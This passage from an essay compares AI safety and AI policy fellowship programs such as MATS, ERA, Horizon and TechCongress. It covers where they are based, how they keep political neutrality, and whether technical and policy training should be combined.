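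Location matters too, because much of the benefit of a placement fellowship is the people a fellow meets. MATS is mainly in Berkeley and London, and ERA is in Cambridge. Someone who wants to work for the Senate needs to know people in Washington, and Horizon can introduce her to dozens of them in a weekend.

Politics gives policy programs another reason to stay separate from technical ones. Of TechCongress's 15 fellows in 2026, eight were working for Democrats, six for Republicans, and one for a committee whose entry doesn't specify a side. A program can place fellows with both parties only if both trust it. Many technical programs have close ties to AI companies, effective altruism or both, and in 2026 either could make a congressional office nervous. A separate policy program can keep some distance from them, but its fellows may have no one to ask when a technical question comes up.

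Joint training seems most useful for people going into technical governance or a safety institute, who will need both skills every week. Future Senate aides and interpretability researchers probably gain more from separate programs, with perhaps a few days of the other subject. They can still switch later. Field, Tzifa-Kratira and Duff all did two fellowships in succession, and Clay found that 11% of alumni went on to another fellowship after the one he was studying, which he thought didn't look very efficient. But one reader pointed out that some people need six months to change careers instead of three, which seems reasonable for somebody moving from interpretability to export controls.
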